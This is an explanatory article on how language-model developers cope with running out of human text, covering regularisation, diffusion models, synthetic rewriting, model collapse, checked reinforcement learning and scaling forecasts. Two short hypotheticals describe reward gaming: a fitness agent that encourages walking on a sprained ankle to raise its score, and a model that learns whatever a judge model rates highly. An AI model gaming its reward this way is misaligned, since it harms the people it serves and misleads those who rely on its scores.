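Strong weight decay is the easiest of these methods to adopt because it takes no extra compute. Lovelace and colleagues found that raising weight decay tenfold reduced the overfitting constant P by about 70%. With 250 million tokens and 10¹⁹ operations, strong weight decay lowered the loss from 3.14 to 3.01. It slightly worsened models that saw each token only once, so it is worthwhile only when a developer has a lot of compute relative to text. Chai and Xiong used no weight decay, so a well-regularised model may get more from repeated text than their half-value formula predicts.

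### Changing the text on each pass

Image researchers have long used data augmentation, which means flipping, cropping and recolouring pictures so that a network never sees the same one twice. Text is harder to alter without spoiling it, but Chen and colleagues found several changes that helped their small model. Replacing 15% of the input tokens with random ones lowered the minimum loss from 4.015 to 3.841. The model still had to predict the original text, so it couldn't rely on recognising a memorised sequence. Training it to predict half of the passages backwards lowered the loss to 3.910, and sometimes training it to predict a token further ahead lowered it to 3.870. Combining all three methods, with less random replacement, lowered it to 3.805.

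But Chen and colleagues used very weak weight decay, so augmentation may have been fixing a problem that stronger weight decay would also have fixed. In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly by tuning the weight decay first, then also training each model to predict the next token from copies of the text with some tokens hidden. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 100 million unique tokens, the loss fell from 3.347 to 3.317. The improvement was consistent across model sizes, but Xu and colleagues estimate that it was equivalent to having only about 1.3 times as much text. The two studies used different models and data, but the much smaller gain suggests that noise and weight decay have partly the same effect.

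Chai and Xiong tried a gentler kind of noise, splitting the same words into tokens differently each time. This raised loss when they trained for four epochs or fewer and lowered it at eight or more. Noise therefore helps when text is repeated many times, but a developer who plans only a few epochs may be better off without it.

Changing the network instead of the text can also slow memorisation. In the sparse training that Wu and colleagues studied, a large share of the parameters is zero at any moment. The training program regularly removes the weakest active parameters and activates others at random, which spreads the effect of repeated text over a larger network. With half of the parameters at zero, K rose from 4.4 to about 6.9. For five passes over 100 trillion tokens, this would raise the equivalent amount of fresh text from 363 trillion to 404 trillion tokens, a gain of only 11%, though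 the advantage grows with more passes.

### The claims for diffusion models

An ordinary language model predicts text from left to right, while a masked diffusion model learns by filling in gaps. The training program hides a random share of the tokens in a passage, from almost none to almost all, and the model predicts them from the remaining tokens on both sides. Each pass hides different tokens, so the model can practice on new problems from the same passage.

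In *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained 100 models of each kind on between 25 million and 100 million unique tokens. With 100 million tokens, the ordinary models did best at about 50 epochs and then got worse, while the diffusion models were still improving at 500 epochs. Using the formula for D′, they estimated K at about 500 for diffusion models, compared with 15 for ordinary ones. Taken literally, a K of 500 would mean that 100 trillion tokens could be worth at most about 50,000 trillion, up from 1,600 trillion.

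Ni and colleagues reported a smaller advantage that is easier to interpret. A diffusion model with a billion parameters, trained on 500 million unique tokens, matched an ordinary one trained on 1.5 billion. They also trained a diffusion model and an ordinary one, each with 1.7 billion parameters, on 10 billion tokens of Python code for about 150 epochs. The diffusion model overtook the ordinary one on coding tests.

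Diffusion models need a lot of compute to gain this advantage. Earlier studies cited by Prabhudesai and colleagues found that these models can take up to 16 times as much compute as ordinary models to reach the same loss when every token is new. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a companion study by the same group, found that a diffusion model trained for a single epoch needs two to five times as much text as an ordinary model with the same compute. It also estimates that a model with 10 billion parameters could train on a trillion tokens for about 1,100 epochs before its loss began to rise. That would mean processing 1,100 trillion tokens, thousands of times the roughly 260 billion in the larger single-epoch runs behind the group's compute scaling law.

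A more basic objection is that the ordinary models in these comparisons may have been poorly trained for repeated text. Prabhudesai and colleagues used the standard weight decay of 0.1 for both kinds. Xu and colleagues repeated the comparison with 257 million parameters and 100 million unique tokens, then increased the weight decay:

| Model | Loss with standard weight decay | Loss with strong weight decay |
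|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.88 | 3.42 |
| Diffusion | 3.60 | 3.48 |

The diffusion model's lead disappeared. The remaining difference doesn't show that the ordinary model was better, because the method used to measure a diffusion model's loss gives only an upper limit. But most of the diffusion models' reported advantage seems to have come from weak regularisation of the ordinary models. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025) attributes most of the benefit to randomly removing tokens, and also reports that ordinary models can do as well or better with suitable regularisation.

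Ni and colleagues had tried adding noise to ordinary language models and found that it helped but didn't close the gap with diffusion models. They didn't combine it with weight decay as strong as Xu and colleagues used, so the later comparison is more convincing. Diffusion may still have advantages at larger scales, but a developer short of text can get most of the benefit with ordinary language models.

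### How little text people need

Children learn from far less language than any of these projections assume. Recordings used by the BabyLM Challenge, a competition to train language models on child-sized amounts of text, suggest that a child hears between 2 million and 7 million words a year, or between 24 million and 84 million by the age of 12. Alibaba's Qwen3 models were trained on about 36 trillion tokens, or 29 trillion words, which is at least 340,000 times as many as a 12-year-old has heard. Even someone who read at 250 words a minute for two hours every day would get through only about 550 million words in 50 years.

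The BabyLM competition began in 2023 and gave competitors a choice of 100 million or 10 million words, including transcribed conversation, film subtitles and children's books. The tests covered grammar and simple language understanding. In one, a model is given two nearly identical sentences and should assign a higher probability to the grammatical one. Warstadt and colleagues (2023) reported in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that the winning entries outperformed models trained on trillions of words. Improvements to the network and the training method helped. Many competitors tried to imitate childhood by starting with simple text before harder text, but this mostly didn't help.

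The winning entry in the second competition, in 2024, combined ordinary next-token prediction with filling in hidden words, similar to the method that Xu and colleagues later found useful. Hu and colleagues (2024) reported the results and found that entries with more training compute tended to score higher. Competitors could repeat the text as often as they liked, so some models processed far more words than any child hears. The organisers later limited training to ten passes through the text.

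These results show that a network can learn a lot of English grammar from about as many words as a child hears, but not that it can acquire the breadth of a modern language model from so little text. Nobody could learn organic chemistry, Portuguese and contract law from a collection of children's books and film subtitles. Part of the gap between people and machines therefore reflects how much more the machines know. It would be fairer to compare how much text each needs to learn the same thing, and for grammar at least, the difference is much smaller than a factor of 340,000.

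Another objection is that children learn from more than words. They see, touch and move, and they can ask a question when they don't understand. The psychologist Michael Frank argued in 2023 that existing concepts, the other senses and social interaction might all help explain why children need so much less language than models do. Blind children learn language too, so a huge amount of visual data isn't essential, though some might still help. The second BabyLM competition had a section for models trained on both text and images, but no entry beat the organisers' baseline models. Perhaps a still picture with a caption teaches less than a parent who holds up a cup and says "cup".

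Evolution may account for more of the gap. A newborn's brain is the product of hundreds of millions of years of selection, while a language model starts with random parameters. On this view, pretraining should be compared with evolution and childhood together. But the size of the human genome limits how much knowledge evolution could have passed on. The genome has about 3 billion letters, each of which can carry at most 2 bits, so it holds no more than 750 megabytes. That is equivalent to about 190 million tokens of text, and most of the genome has nothing to do with the brain. Genes can't contain anything like the knowledge in a modern training set, but they could specify a brain that learns very efficiently, much as a short program can specify how to train an enormous network.

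If evolution provided an efficient learning method, developers might find one of their own without trillions more tokens. The human example shows only that such a method is possible in a brain with a body and other people around it, not how to develop one for a model or how long that would take.

The improvements measured so far are much smaller by comparison. If training sets kept growing 2.4-fold a year, a method worth 1.3 times as much text would delay running out of text by less than four months, and one worth 5.17 times as much would delay it by just under two years. A hundredfold gain would add more than five years, but language models would still need far more words than a child does.

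## Can new training data be made?

Developers can also try to add to the supply of text. Villalobos and colleagues cite a 2024 report that OpenAI's models alone were generating about 100 billion words a day. That is 36.5 trillion words a year, or about 46 trillion tokens, nearly half of the roughly 100 trillion tokens of usable human text on the web. So it is easy to get more text, but harder to get text that teaches a model something. Developers have tried using text that models write, attempts at tasks that a program can check, and work by paid people.

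### When models learn from their own output

Suppose one page in a thousand is about repairing church organs, and a model has learned this frequency perfectly. A developer uses it to generate 1,000 pages and trains the next model on nothing else. The chance that none of those pages is about organ repair is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. If that happens, the second model won't learn about the subject or write about it, so no later model can learn about it either. If a page or two is about organ repair, there is a similar risk of losing the subject in the next round. Repeating this process removes rare subjects one by one, but nearly always preserves common ones.

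Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this decline model collapse. They show that if each generation learns only from a fixed-size sample of the previous generation's output, the process eventually ends with a model that produces the same thing every time. Sampling alone is enough to cause this, even if each model learns its training data perfectly. Real networks learn imperfectly, and each model also learns the previous model's mistakes, so errors build up in addition to the losses from sampling.

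Their language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, which they trained further on Wikipedia articles. They cut the articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model generate the next 64 tokens after each block. This produced an artificial collection as large as the original. They trained the next model on it and repeated the process for several generations. They measured the results by perplexity, another way of expressing loss. A perplexity of 34 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice between 34 equally likely tokens.

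Training on the real articles had lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. Later generations that received no real text lost between 20 and 28 points of this improvement. When each generation also trained on a random 10% of the original articles, the damage was minor. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with black, white, blue, red and yellow tails.

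The study is famous for its jackrabbits, but its average results were less dramatic. Even the worst models predicted Wikipedia much better than OPT-125m had before it was trained on any Wikipedia articles. The decline may also have been faster because Shumailov and colleagues generated text with beam search, which looks for highly probable continuations and so tends to leave out unusual ones.

### Adding to human text instead of replacing it

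Nobody has to throw away the human text after each generation. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing old data with keeping it. They trained networks with 9 million to 125 million parameters on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, then had each model write a new collection of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, loss on the original kind of story rose with each generation. When the researchers added the new stories to everything that came before, loss stayed the same or fell. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written TinyStories in the first place, so the "real" data in this experiment was also synthetic.)

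A simple mathematical version, in which each model fits a linear formula to noisy data, shows why keeping the old data helps. If new data replaces old, every generation adds the same amount of error, so the total after n generations is proportional to n. If the data accumulates, the newest batch is 1/i of the collection at generation i, and the error it adds shrinks in proportion to 1/i². The total error is then proportional to 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …, which never exceeds 1.65, however many generations there are.

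A bigger training set isn't enough on its own. Gerstgrasser and colleagues also tested one that grew at the same rate but contained only the latest model's stories. Performance still got worse, though more slowly. In the mathematical version, the errors add up to 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows without limit but reaches only about 5.2 after 100 generations.

Other results are less reassuring. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) cites work by Kazdan and colleagues in which models trained on accumulated data ended up worse than a model trained only on real data. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result by Dohmatob and colleagues that collapse persists even when real and synthetic data are mixed. The disagreement is partly about what "collapse" means. Gerstgrasser and colleagues use it to mean error that keeps growing from one generation to the next, but a model can avoid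 that and still be permanently worse than it would have been without the synthetic text. In their experiment with pictures of faces, accumulation preserved the main differences between people but lost details such as glasses.

Frontier models therefore seem unlikely to collapse suddenly while developers keep their old archives. A gradual loss of rare material is a more realistic worry, because about a quarter of web pages now contain AI writing and developers collecting new text can't remove all of it.

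### Rewriting what people wrote

In all these experiments, models wrote more or less freely and nobody selected the results. Developers who use synthetic text for pretraining more often start with a web page written by a person and ask a model to rewrite it as an encyclopedia article, a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. A rambling forum post about a dripping tap might become a numbered guide to changing a washer. Because each rewrite begins with something a person wrote, rare subjects keep entering the training set, which removes the main cause of collapse.

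Maini and colleagues introduced this approach, called WRAP, in 2024. DatologyAI's *BeyondWeb* (2025) reports that WRAP made pretraining more than three times as fast. The paper also lists Kimi K2, Qwen-2.5, Grok and GPT-5 among the models whose developers have reported using rewriting or benefiting from it.

The benefit of synthetic text depends on how much of it is mixed with web text. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on different mixtures of the two. Training only on rewritten web pages was no faster than training on ordinary web pages. But when the training set was large, models trained on one-third rewrites and two-thirds web pages reached the same loss five to ten times faster. The best share of rewrites settled at around 30%.

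They also tried textbooks that a model had written from keywords and outlines. Training on these alone gave notably worse results than training on web pages, and mixtures containing them showed some of the patterns expected from model collapse. This fits the explanation above, because a keyword leaves much more for the model to fill in than a whole page does.

The speed-up is partly a result of Kang and colleagues comparing the rewrites with unfiltered Common Crawl text, which a rewriting model could improve just by turning messy pages into clear English. A developer who already filters carefully should expect a smaller speed-up. Kang and colleagues also didn't count the compute needed to generate the rewrites.

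Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, do count it. Their formula for the total is:

C = 6 × N × D + 4 × M × R × D

N is the size of the new model, D is the number of training tokens, R is the share of those tokens that are rewrites, and M is the size of the rewriting model. The 4 is there because the rewriter reads each document and then writes a new version, at about two operations per parameter for each token. If both models are the same size, a rewritten token takes about two-thirds more computation than a human-written one. If a model with 1.7 billion parameters does the rewriting for one with 22 billion, the extra computation is only about 5%.

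The best share of rewrites therefore tends to rise with the computing budget. For predicting a broad range of text, it was below 10% at 3 × 10¹⁸ operations and 32% at 10²². For mathematics and code, it rose to 100%. These figures apply to one collection of educational web pages. Rewrites also helped on another collection, but less.

### How much human text is a rewrite worth?

In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) estimated how much extra human text would give the same gain. They had an existing model, Llama 3.1 8B, rewrite 200 million tokens of web pages in the style of Wikipedia, up to 32 times per page. They then trained models with 300 million parameters and tested them on ordinary web pages. Loss fell from 3.55 to 3.41, which they estimate is equivalent to having 1.48 times as much human text. More than 32 rewrites per page would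 probably have added little.

A synthetic token here is worth about a fortieth of a human one. The average rewrite had 708 tokens, so 32 rewrites of each of 164,000 pages come to about 3.7 billion tokens, which are equivalent to only another 96 million tokens of human text.

Turning each page into one long document increased the gain further. Joining all the rewrites of a page, with the original at the end, raised it to 1.64 times. Splitting each page into pieces and inserting a model's reasoning about how one piece leads to the next raised it to 1.80 times. The advantage of these "megadocs" over separate rewrites was still growing at 32 versions per page. The gains also added to those from averaging several models, so the benefits of the two methods don't fully overlap.

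Some studies report much larger gains. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) found that a model with 1.1 billion parameters did slightly better with text generated from a small collection than with a full set of unique text, scoring 0.558 compared with 0.556. For a smaller model, the best gain was equivalent to having 8.6 times as much text. The choice of test is one likely reason for the difference. A list of questions and answers looks more like an exam than a web page does, so training on it could improve exam scores much more than the prediction of web pages.

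### Does rewriting add anything new?

New training data can add information about the world if the process that makes it draws on an outside source connected with the truth. Without such a source, the process is limited by the data processing inequality, a theorem that no amount of processing can increase the information a dataset contains about what it describes. If a model has learned about the world only from a certain set of pages, whatever it writes can't contain more information about the world than those pages did. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) points out that the theorem applies only to a closed process, and a process with randomness inside it is still closed.

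The theorem also ignores the difficulty of learning. A large number already determines its prime factors, so writing them down adds no information in this sense, yet finding them could take a computer years. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi et al., 2026) proposes "epiplexity", a measure of what a learner with limited compute can extract from data. By this measure, computation can create useful information, just as a worked solution can teach a student a lot even if it follows entirely from the textbook. Putting the same data in a better order can also create useful information.

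So rewriting might help in two ways. It might bring in knowledge that the rewriting model acquired elsewhere, or it might make existing knowledge easier to learn. Only the second would help a developer who has already used all the good text. *BeyondWeb* has evidence about both, from models with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens:

| Training text | Average score on 14 tests |
|---|---|
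| 10 billion tokens of web pages, used twice | 45.5% |
| 20 billion tokens of different web pages | 46.2% |
| Web pages plus a model's continuations of them | 46.2% |
| Web pages plus plain summaries | 46.7% |
| Web pages plus synthetic textbooks, blog posts and stories | 47.1% |
| Web pages plus DatologyAI's own rewrites | 50.4% |

Summaries did almost as well as synthetic textbooks and similar material written by a much larger model, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from stating the same facts in fewer words. DatologyAI also found little gain from rewriting models with more than 3 billion parameters. If the main benefit came from the rewriting model's own knowledge, larger models, which contain more knowledge, should have helped more.

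The table doesn't establish that careful rewriting can break through the "data wall", although DatologyAI, which sells data curation, concludes that it can. As DatologyAI acknowledges, the model that wrote the continuations had been trained on far more than 20 billion tokens, and the same objection applies to other rewriters. A small project can draw on the knowledge of a model trained on the web, but the developer of the largest model has no larger one to use.

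Roberts and colleagues' results show that a new model can gain knowledge from the model that rewrites its training data. Their web pages contained little code, but the rewriting model had been trained on a lot of it. On a test covering 100 programming languages, adding rewrites lowered the new model's loss from 1.11 to 0.69 bits per byte, compared with 0.51 for the rewriting model. On Wikipedia, for which the web pages were already good training data, the loss fell only from 0.73 to 0.72.

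They also report that the new model predicted text better than its rewriter on 10 of 16 collections, with about a tenth of the training compute. A model trained without any rewrites beat the rewriter on six of them, which makes the result a little less impressive. Still, the rewriter's ability clearly didn't limit how good the new model could become.

Their most useful experiment removed nearly all the knowledge borrowed from a stronger model. They trained a rewriter on 5 billion tokens of human text, had it rewrite that text, and trained a new model of the same size on a mixture of the originals and the rewrites. The only outside help was 7 million tokens of example rewrites from a stronger model, equal to about 0.14% of the original text. At every size up to 3 billion parameters, the mixture gave a lower loss than the best run on human text alone. For the largest model, the best share of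 rewrites was 13% with a training budget equal to three passes over the text, and 71% with a budget equal to 24 passes.

Rewriting can therefore make text easier to learn from, even without a better-informed model. Some of the gain probably comes from reduced overfitting, since a rewrite repeats the text in varied form and the runs on human text alone got worse after about three passes. On question-answering tests, human text alone was still best for budgets of up to six passes. Rewriting looks like a good way to get more from a fixed set of text, but these experiments give no evidence that a developer can keep improving a model by rewriting the same text indefinitely.

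### Attempts that a program can check

A chess program that plays against itself has an outside source of information, because the rules determine who won. Villalobos and colleagues cite AlphaZero, which learned from games against itself, and AlphaGeometry, which trained entirely on synthetic geometry problems. Developers now use the same principle to train language models. A program can compare a model's final answer to a math problem with the known answer, check a formal proof line by line, or run the model's code through a set of tests.

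The Chinese company DeepSeek described one such run in unusual detail in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, Nature, 2025). The researchers took a pretrained language model and gave it problems without worked solutions. At each training step, the model made 16 attempts at each of 32 problems, and a program scored each attempt. Training then made the better attempts at each problem more probable and the worse ones less so.

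Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right and score 1, while the other 12 score 0. The average is 0.25, so a right attempt is 0.75 above it and a wrong one is 0.25 below. The size of each adjustment depends on these differences. If all 16 attempts are right or all are wrong, the differences are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

The model's average score on the 2024 AIME mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over 10,400 training steps. When it answered each question many times and only its most common answer counted, it scored 86.7%. Nobody had shown it how to solve the problems, though people had written the problems and the answers used for scoring.

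### What the checker contributes

If a model gets 60% of a certain kind of problem right, training it on all its own answers teaches it to be right 60% of the time. But if a checker first removes the wrong answers, which the model couldn't do by itself, the model trains only on correct ones.

Each right-or-wrong score carries at most one bit of information, though, so the roughly 5.3 million attempts in DeepSeek's run produced less than 0.7 megabytes, under a quarter of the text of *War and Peace*. That can't have been enough to teach the model mathematics from nothing, but it could indicate which of the model's existing habits led to correct answers.

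The argument of Finzi and colleagues suggests that counting bits can also mislead. The rules of chess fit on a few pages, yet AlphaZero learned to play far better than any human by working out their consequences over millions of games. A proof checker is similar, because a few short laws of logic have endless consequences. In such fields, compute can take the place of human data.

The result of a laboratory experiment or a sale to a customer may not follow from anything already written down. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, argue that human data is reaching its limits as a source of progress. They expect agents to learn mostly from their own experience, over long periods and with rewards based on real-world measurements. They point to AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that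 started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated 100 million more.

### Where nobody can check the answer

AlphaProof is an easy case because a program can check a proof in seconds. Silver and Sutton suggest that an agent could help a person get fit, with its reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. But these measurements arrive slowly and depend on many other things. They also aren't quite what the person wants, so an agent could score well by encouraging someone to walk on a sprained ankle.

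Much intellectual work can't be fully checked by a program. A program can check that a divorce lawyer's letter cites real cases, but not that it will persuade the other side to settle. Developers can instead use a second model as the judge, or ask people to rate the results. This can help because good work is often easier to recognise than to produce. But if the second model learned from the same text as the first, it adds little new information, and the first may just learn to produce whatever the second rates highly. Villalobos and colleagues said in 2024 that it was unclear whether the success of synthetic data would extend to fields where answers are hard to verify.

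Simulation extends the method somewhat. A robot in a simulated warehouse can get feedback on whether it dropped a box. However, people must understand a process to simulate it accurately, so simulation works better for falling boxes than for living cells.

Skills learned on problems with checkable answers may also carry over to problems whose answers are harder to check. A model that has learned to test its assumptions and go back when it finds a contradiction could do the same in a legal argument. How far these skills carry over has to be tested on those other problems, since it can't be inferred from good results in mathematics.

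### New abilities or old ones?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or brings out those the model had already acquired from text. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (Yue et al., 2025) compared models before and after this training. The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the original models caught up and overtook them when each model had many attempts and any correct one counted. This suggests that reinforcement learning makes good answers the model could already produce more likely, but doesn't add new ones and may even remove some.

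Liu and colleagues at Nvidia reached a different conclusion in *ProRL* (2025). They trained a small model for much longer and on a wider range of tasks, and report that it solved some problems the original model failed no matter how many attempts it had. Both results can be true if short training mostly brings out existing abilities and longer training can go further.

The distinction also matters less for long tasks. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and a model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the whole proof about once in 1,000 attempts. If training raises its success rate on each step to 95%, it will complete the proof about 60% of the time. Although the model could already do each step, training has in practice given it the new ability to complete the whole proof.

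Training on checked attempts depends on what the model has already learned from text. If it never solves a problem, every attempt gets the same score and the model has nothing to learn from. Checked attempts supplement pretraining, and a better pretrained model can learn from harder problems.

### Paying people to write

The most direct way to get more human text is to pay people to write it. Villalobos and colleagues imagined 10 million full-time typists, who would produce about 88 trillion tokens a year, almost as much as all the usable text on the web. Their wages would come to hundreds of billions of dollars.

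Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes that people work every day of the year and type without stopping to think. Someone who writes 1,000 good words a day would produce about a twentieth as much, so the project would need 200 million writers. Paying the original 10 million writers only $20,000 each would cost about $2.3 billion per trillion tokens. AI companies have offered $10 a book for existing titles, which comes to about $70 million per trillion tokens.

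AI companies instead buy small amounts of expert work. Will Depue, who has worked as a researcher at OpenAI, estimates in *A Stargate for Data* (July 2026) that they spend roughly $7 billion a year with outside data suppliers, not counting what they do themselves. He mentions a rumour that one supplier, Mercor, has $2 billion in revenue and a few million experts under contract. He gives no source for either figure, so they are best read as an insider's estimates.

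If the whole $7 billion went to experts who charged $100 an hour and wrote 500 words in that time, it would buy 35 billion words, or about 0.04% of the usable web. Companies wouldn't pay this much for so little text if they only wanted volume.

AI developers increasingly want tasks that a model can practise on. An accountant might help to build a copy of a company's bookkeeping system, fill it with realistic invoices and a few deliberate mistakes, and write a program that checks whether the final accounts are right. Developers call this an environment. The accountant does the work once, and a model can then attempt the task thousands of times. This lets paid experts extend automatic checking to jobs where nobody had written down what a correct result looks like.

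Depue thinks developers are running out of public text and are also "quickly running dry of hard tasks" for reinforcement learning. Hard tasks run out because, under DeepSeek's method, a model learns nothing more from a problem it always solves.

### A megaproject for data

In an essay named after Stargate, the huge data-centre project, Depue argues that the internet was a one-time gift to AI, and that developers should now collect data on the same scale as they build computers. He expects spending on data to pass $100 billion a year by 2030, which means it would have to nearly double every year from $7 billion in 2026. His proposals include taking a census of what models still lack, licensing private collections, buying whole companies for their data, and persuading others to stop deleting their records.

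His strongest argument is that no improvement in learning can recover facts that nobody recorded. Much of what people know about their jobs exists only in their heads or in a company's files. He predicts that models would be as good at accounting, law and many medical tasks as they are at programming if developers had equally good data for them. That is plausible, but programs can also be checked unusually easily and reliably, and more data alone wouldn't make that true of medical work.

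The owners of the data may not want to sell. A reader replied to Depue that a company whose private knowledge gives it an advantage would be foolish to hand it to a developer that also serves its competitors. The same reader suggested models that learn on the job inside each company and send nothing back to the developer. This would take a breakthrough in how models learn from small amounts of data, whereas Depue wants to rely on methods that already work.

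His plan also implies a fairly modest view of what those methods produce. He compares the economy to chess, which turned out not to need general intelligence, and expects developers to automate jobs by covering every application, procedure and unusual case. A person can move from accounting to insurance without a new data industry. If AI systems need one to do the same, they could become extremely useful without being as general as the people they learned from.

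## How much would a shortage of text slow progress toward general AI?

A shortage of text could slow pretraining, slow the growth of AI abilities or delay general AI. Commentators often treat these three effects as the same. Data Stewards' *AI Summer, Data Winter*, for example, moves straight from the exhaustion of text to a possible "structural ceiling" on what AI can do.

A text shortage would affect pretraining most, because pretraining uses by far the most text. But a developer with no new text can still improve a model through reinforcement learning, through better training methods, or by letting it compute for longer before it answers, so abilities can keep growing after pretraining slows. They can also grow for years without producing general AI, if most of the gains come where systems are already strong. For example, a model that is already good at mathematics could get much better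 at it and still be unable to run a small shop for a month.

In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow cites evidence from open models that reinforcement learning works much better on models with more pretraining. Slower pretraining could therefore still hold back the later stages, after a delay.

### How quickly pretraining would slow

Even pretraining wouldn't stop on the day the text ran out, because developers could still make models larger. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that this could be worth up to 100 times more compute before the gains level off. Epoch AI's refitted scaling law gives a somewhat lower limit. Suppose a developer has split its compute in the best way, has used all the text there is, and then spends any extra compute on parameters alone:

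| Compute multiplied by | Equivalent increase if text were unlimited |
|---|---|
| 10 | 6 |
| 100 | 19 |
| Any amount | 56 |

Training compute has grown about fivefold a year, so a tenfold increase takes a little under a year and a half. In a text shortage, pretraining would improve during the first tenfold increase as if compute were growing 3.7-fold a year, and during the second as if compute were only doubling each year. After that, adding compute would bring little further improvement.

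The first year or two of a shortage might be hard to notice from outside. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study which found that better methods cut the compute needed for a given performance by a factor of two to six each year. The uncertainty in that range is larger than the initial effect of running out of text. However, these figures describe loss, and they extrapolate the scaling law far beyond the experiments behind it. Larger models also cost more to run, so a developer might stop enlarging them well before the gains predicted by the scaling law run out.

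### What forecasters expected in 2023 and 2024

Villalobos and colleagues report that in 2023 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, estimated a 10% chance that AI scaling would stagnate for lack of data. That August he guessed that data would "not be a blocker", because the world has many sources of data and developers can generate more, but he wouldn't go into details (Patel, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*). He did think that having to rely on reinforcement learning would slow developers down a bit, because someone has to design the rewards, which next-token prediction doesn't require.

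Progress hasn't stalled, but that is weak evidence of whether his 10% estimate was right, because it would also fit an estimate of 2% or 30%.

The podcaster Patel (2023) wrote *Will scaling work?* as a debate between a believer and a sceptic. The sceptic starts from an estimate that an AI would need 10³⁵ operations of training to write a scientific paper indistinguishable from a person's, and concludes that developers have 100,000 times too little data. By the 20-to-1 rule, 10³⁵ operations require about 580,000 trillion tokens, so the sceptic was assuming a supply of only about 6 trillion. The later estimate of 300 trillion tokens for the effective stock reduces the gap to about 2,000-fold, which is still too large to close.

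The weak part of the argument is the sceptic's estimate of 10³⁵ operations, which is about 200 million times the compute used to train Grok 4. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Training that model can't have taken anywhere near 10³⁵ operations, so the estimate was far too high, at least for mathematics.

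The believer expected reinforcement learning to help make up for the missing text. This training becomes practical once a model gets the right answer one time in 100, because it can then reward that success. The sceptic replied that nobody had shown that it adds to a model's underlying abilities. DeepSeek's R1 later worked much as the believer had expected, but researchers still disagree about the sceptic's point. Patel himself gave a 70% chance that scaling, together with better algorithms and hardware, would lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2040, and a 30% chance that the sceptic was right.

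*AI scaling myths* (2024), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor on their site AI Snake Oil, argued that there is always more data but that it costs more and more to get. They therefore rejected the question of when data would run out. On this view, scaling ends when companies decide it is no longer worth the money, which may happen without any earlier sign in the trend. Similarly, aircraft makers stopped pursuing higher speeds in the 1970s mainly because their customers preferred to save fuel. Narayanan and Kapoor thought language models might have a couple of orders of magnitude of scaling left, or none.

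Their record is mixed. They believed that companies were already using all the readily available sources, but the largest disclosed training set more than doubled in the following year, to 36 trillion tokens (which may include machine-written text). They also pointed to language models' poor results on tests of learning unfamiliar tasks, but scores on one such test, ARC-AGI-3, rose sharply during 2026. Their expectation that self-play would transform only a minority of fields has been more accurate. Their central claim, that there is "virtually no chance" of scaling alone producing AGI, is hard to test because developers no longer rely on scaling alone.

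Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the opposite view in the same year. He considered the shortage of text, which he called the "data wall", a serious problem, but he expected laboratories to get past it and thought AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible". Narayanan and Kapoor called his argument an exercise in extending trend lines. Laboratories have so far kept progress going, as he expected, and the date he gave for AGI has not yet arrived.

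### Data compared with power and chips

A shortage of text matters less if something else stops developers first. In August 2024, Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* estimated the largest training run that each of four constraints would allow by 2030:

| Constraint | Largest possible training run (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| Electricity, using data centres across the US | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
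| Chips | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

Latency is the delay built into each step of training. A larger model needs more steps that must happen one after another, and beyond a certain point extra chips can't speed them up.

Epoch AI concluded that training runs of 2 × 10²⁹ operations would probably be feasible, and that electricity would limit them first, followed by chips. But its estimate for data is much less certain than the others. The range spans a factor of more than 3,000, compared with 100 for electricity, and its low end would rule out the run that Epoch AI considered feasible. By the 20-to-1 rule, that run needs about 820 trillion tokens, roughly twice the effective stock of human text expected for 2028. The forecast therefore already depended on pictures, video or something else to make up the difference.

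Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 report commissioned by Google DeepMind, makes that assumption explicit. Epoch AI expects the largest models of 2030 to take about 10²⁹ operations to train. It says human-written text might run out before then, but doesn't expect a lack of data to stop the growth of compute. Pictures, audio and video might enlarge the public stock of training data tenfold or more, if training on them improves useful abilities as much as training on text does. Reasoning training also needs very little human material. Epoch AI cites an estimate that DeepSeek used tens of millions of human-made tokens to generate trillions of new ones, at least 10,000 times as many.

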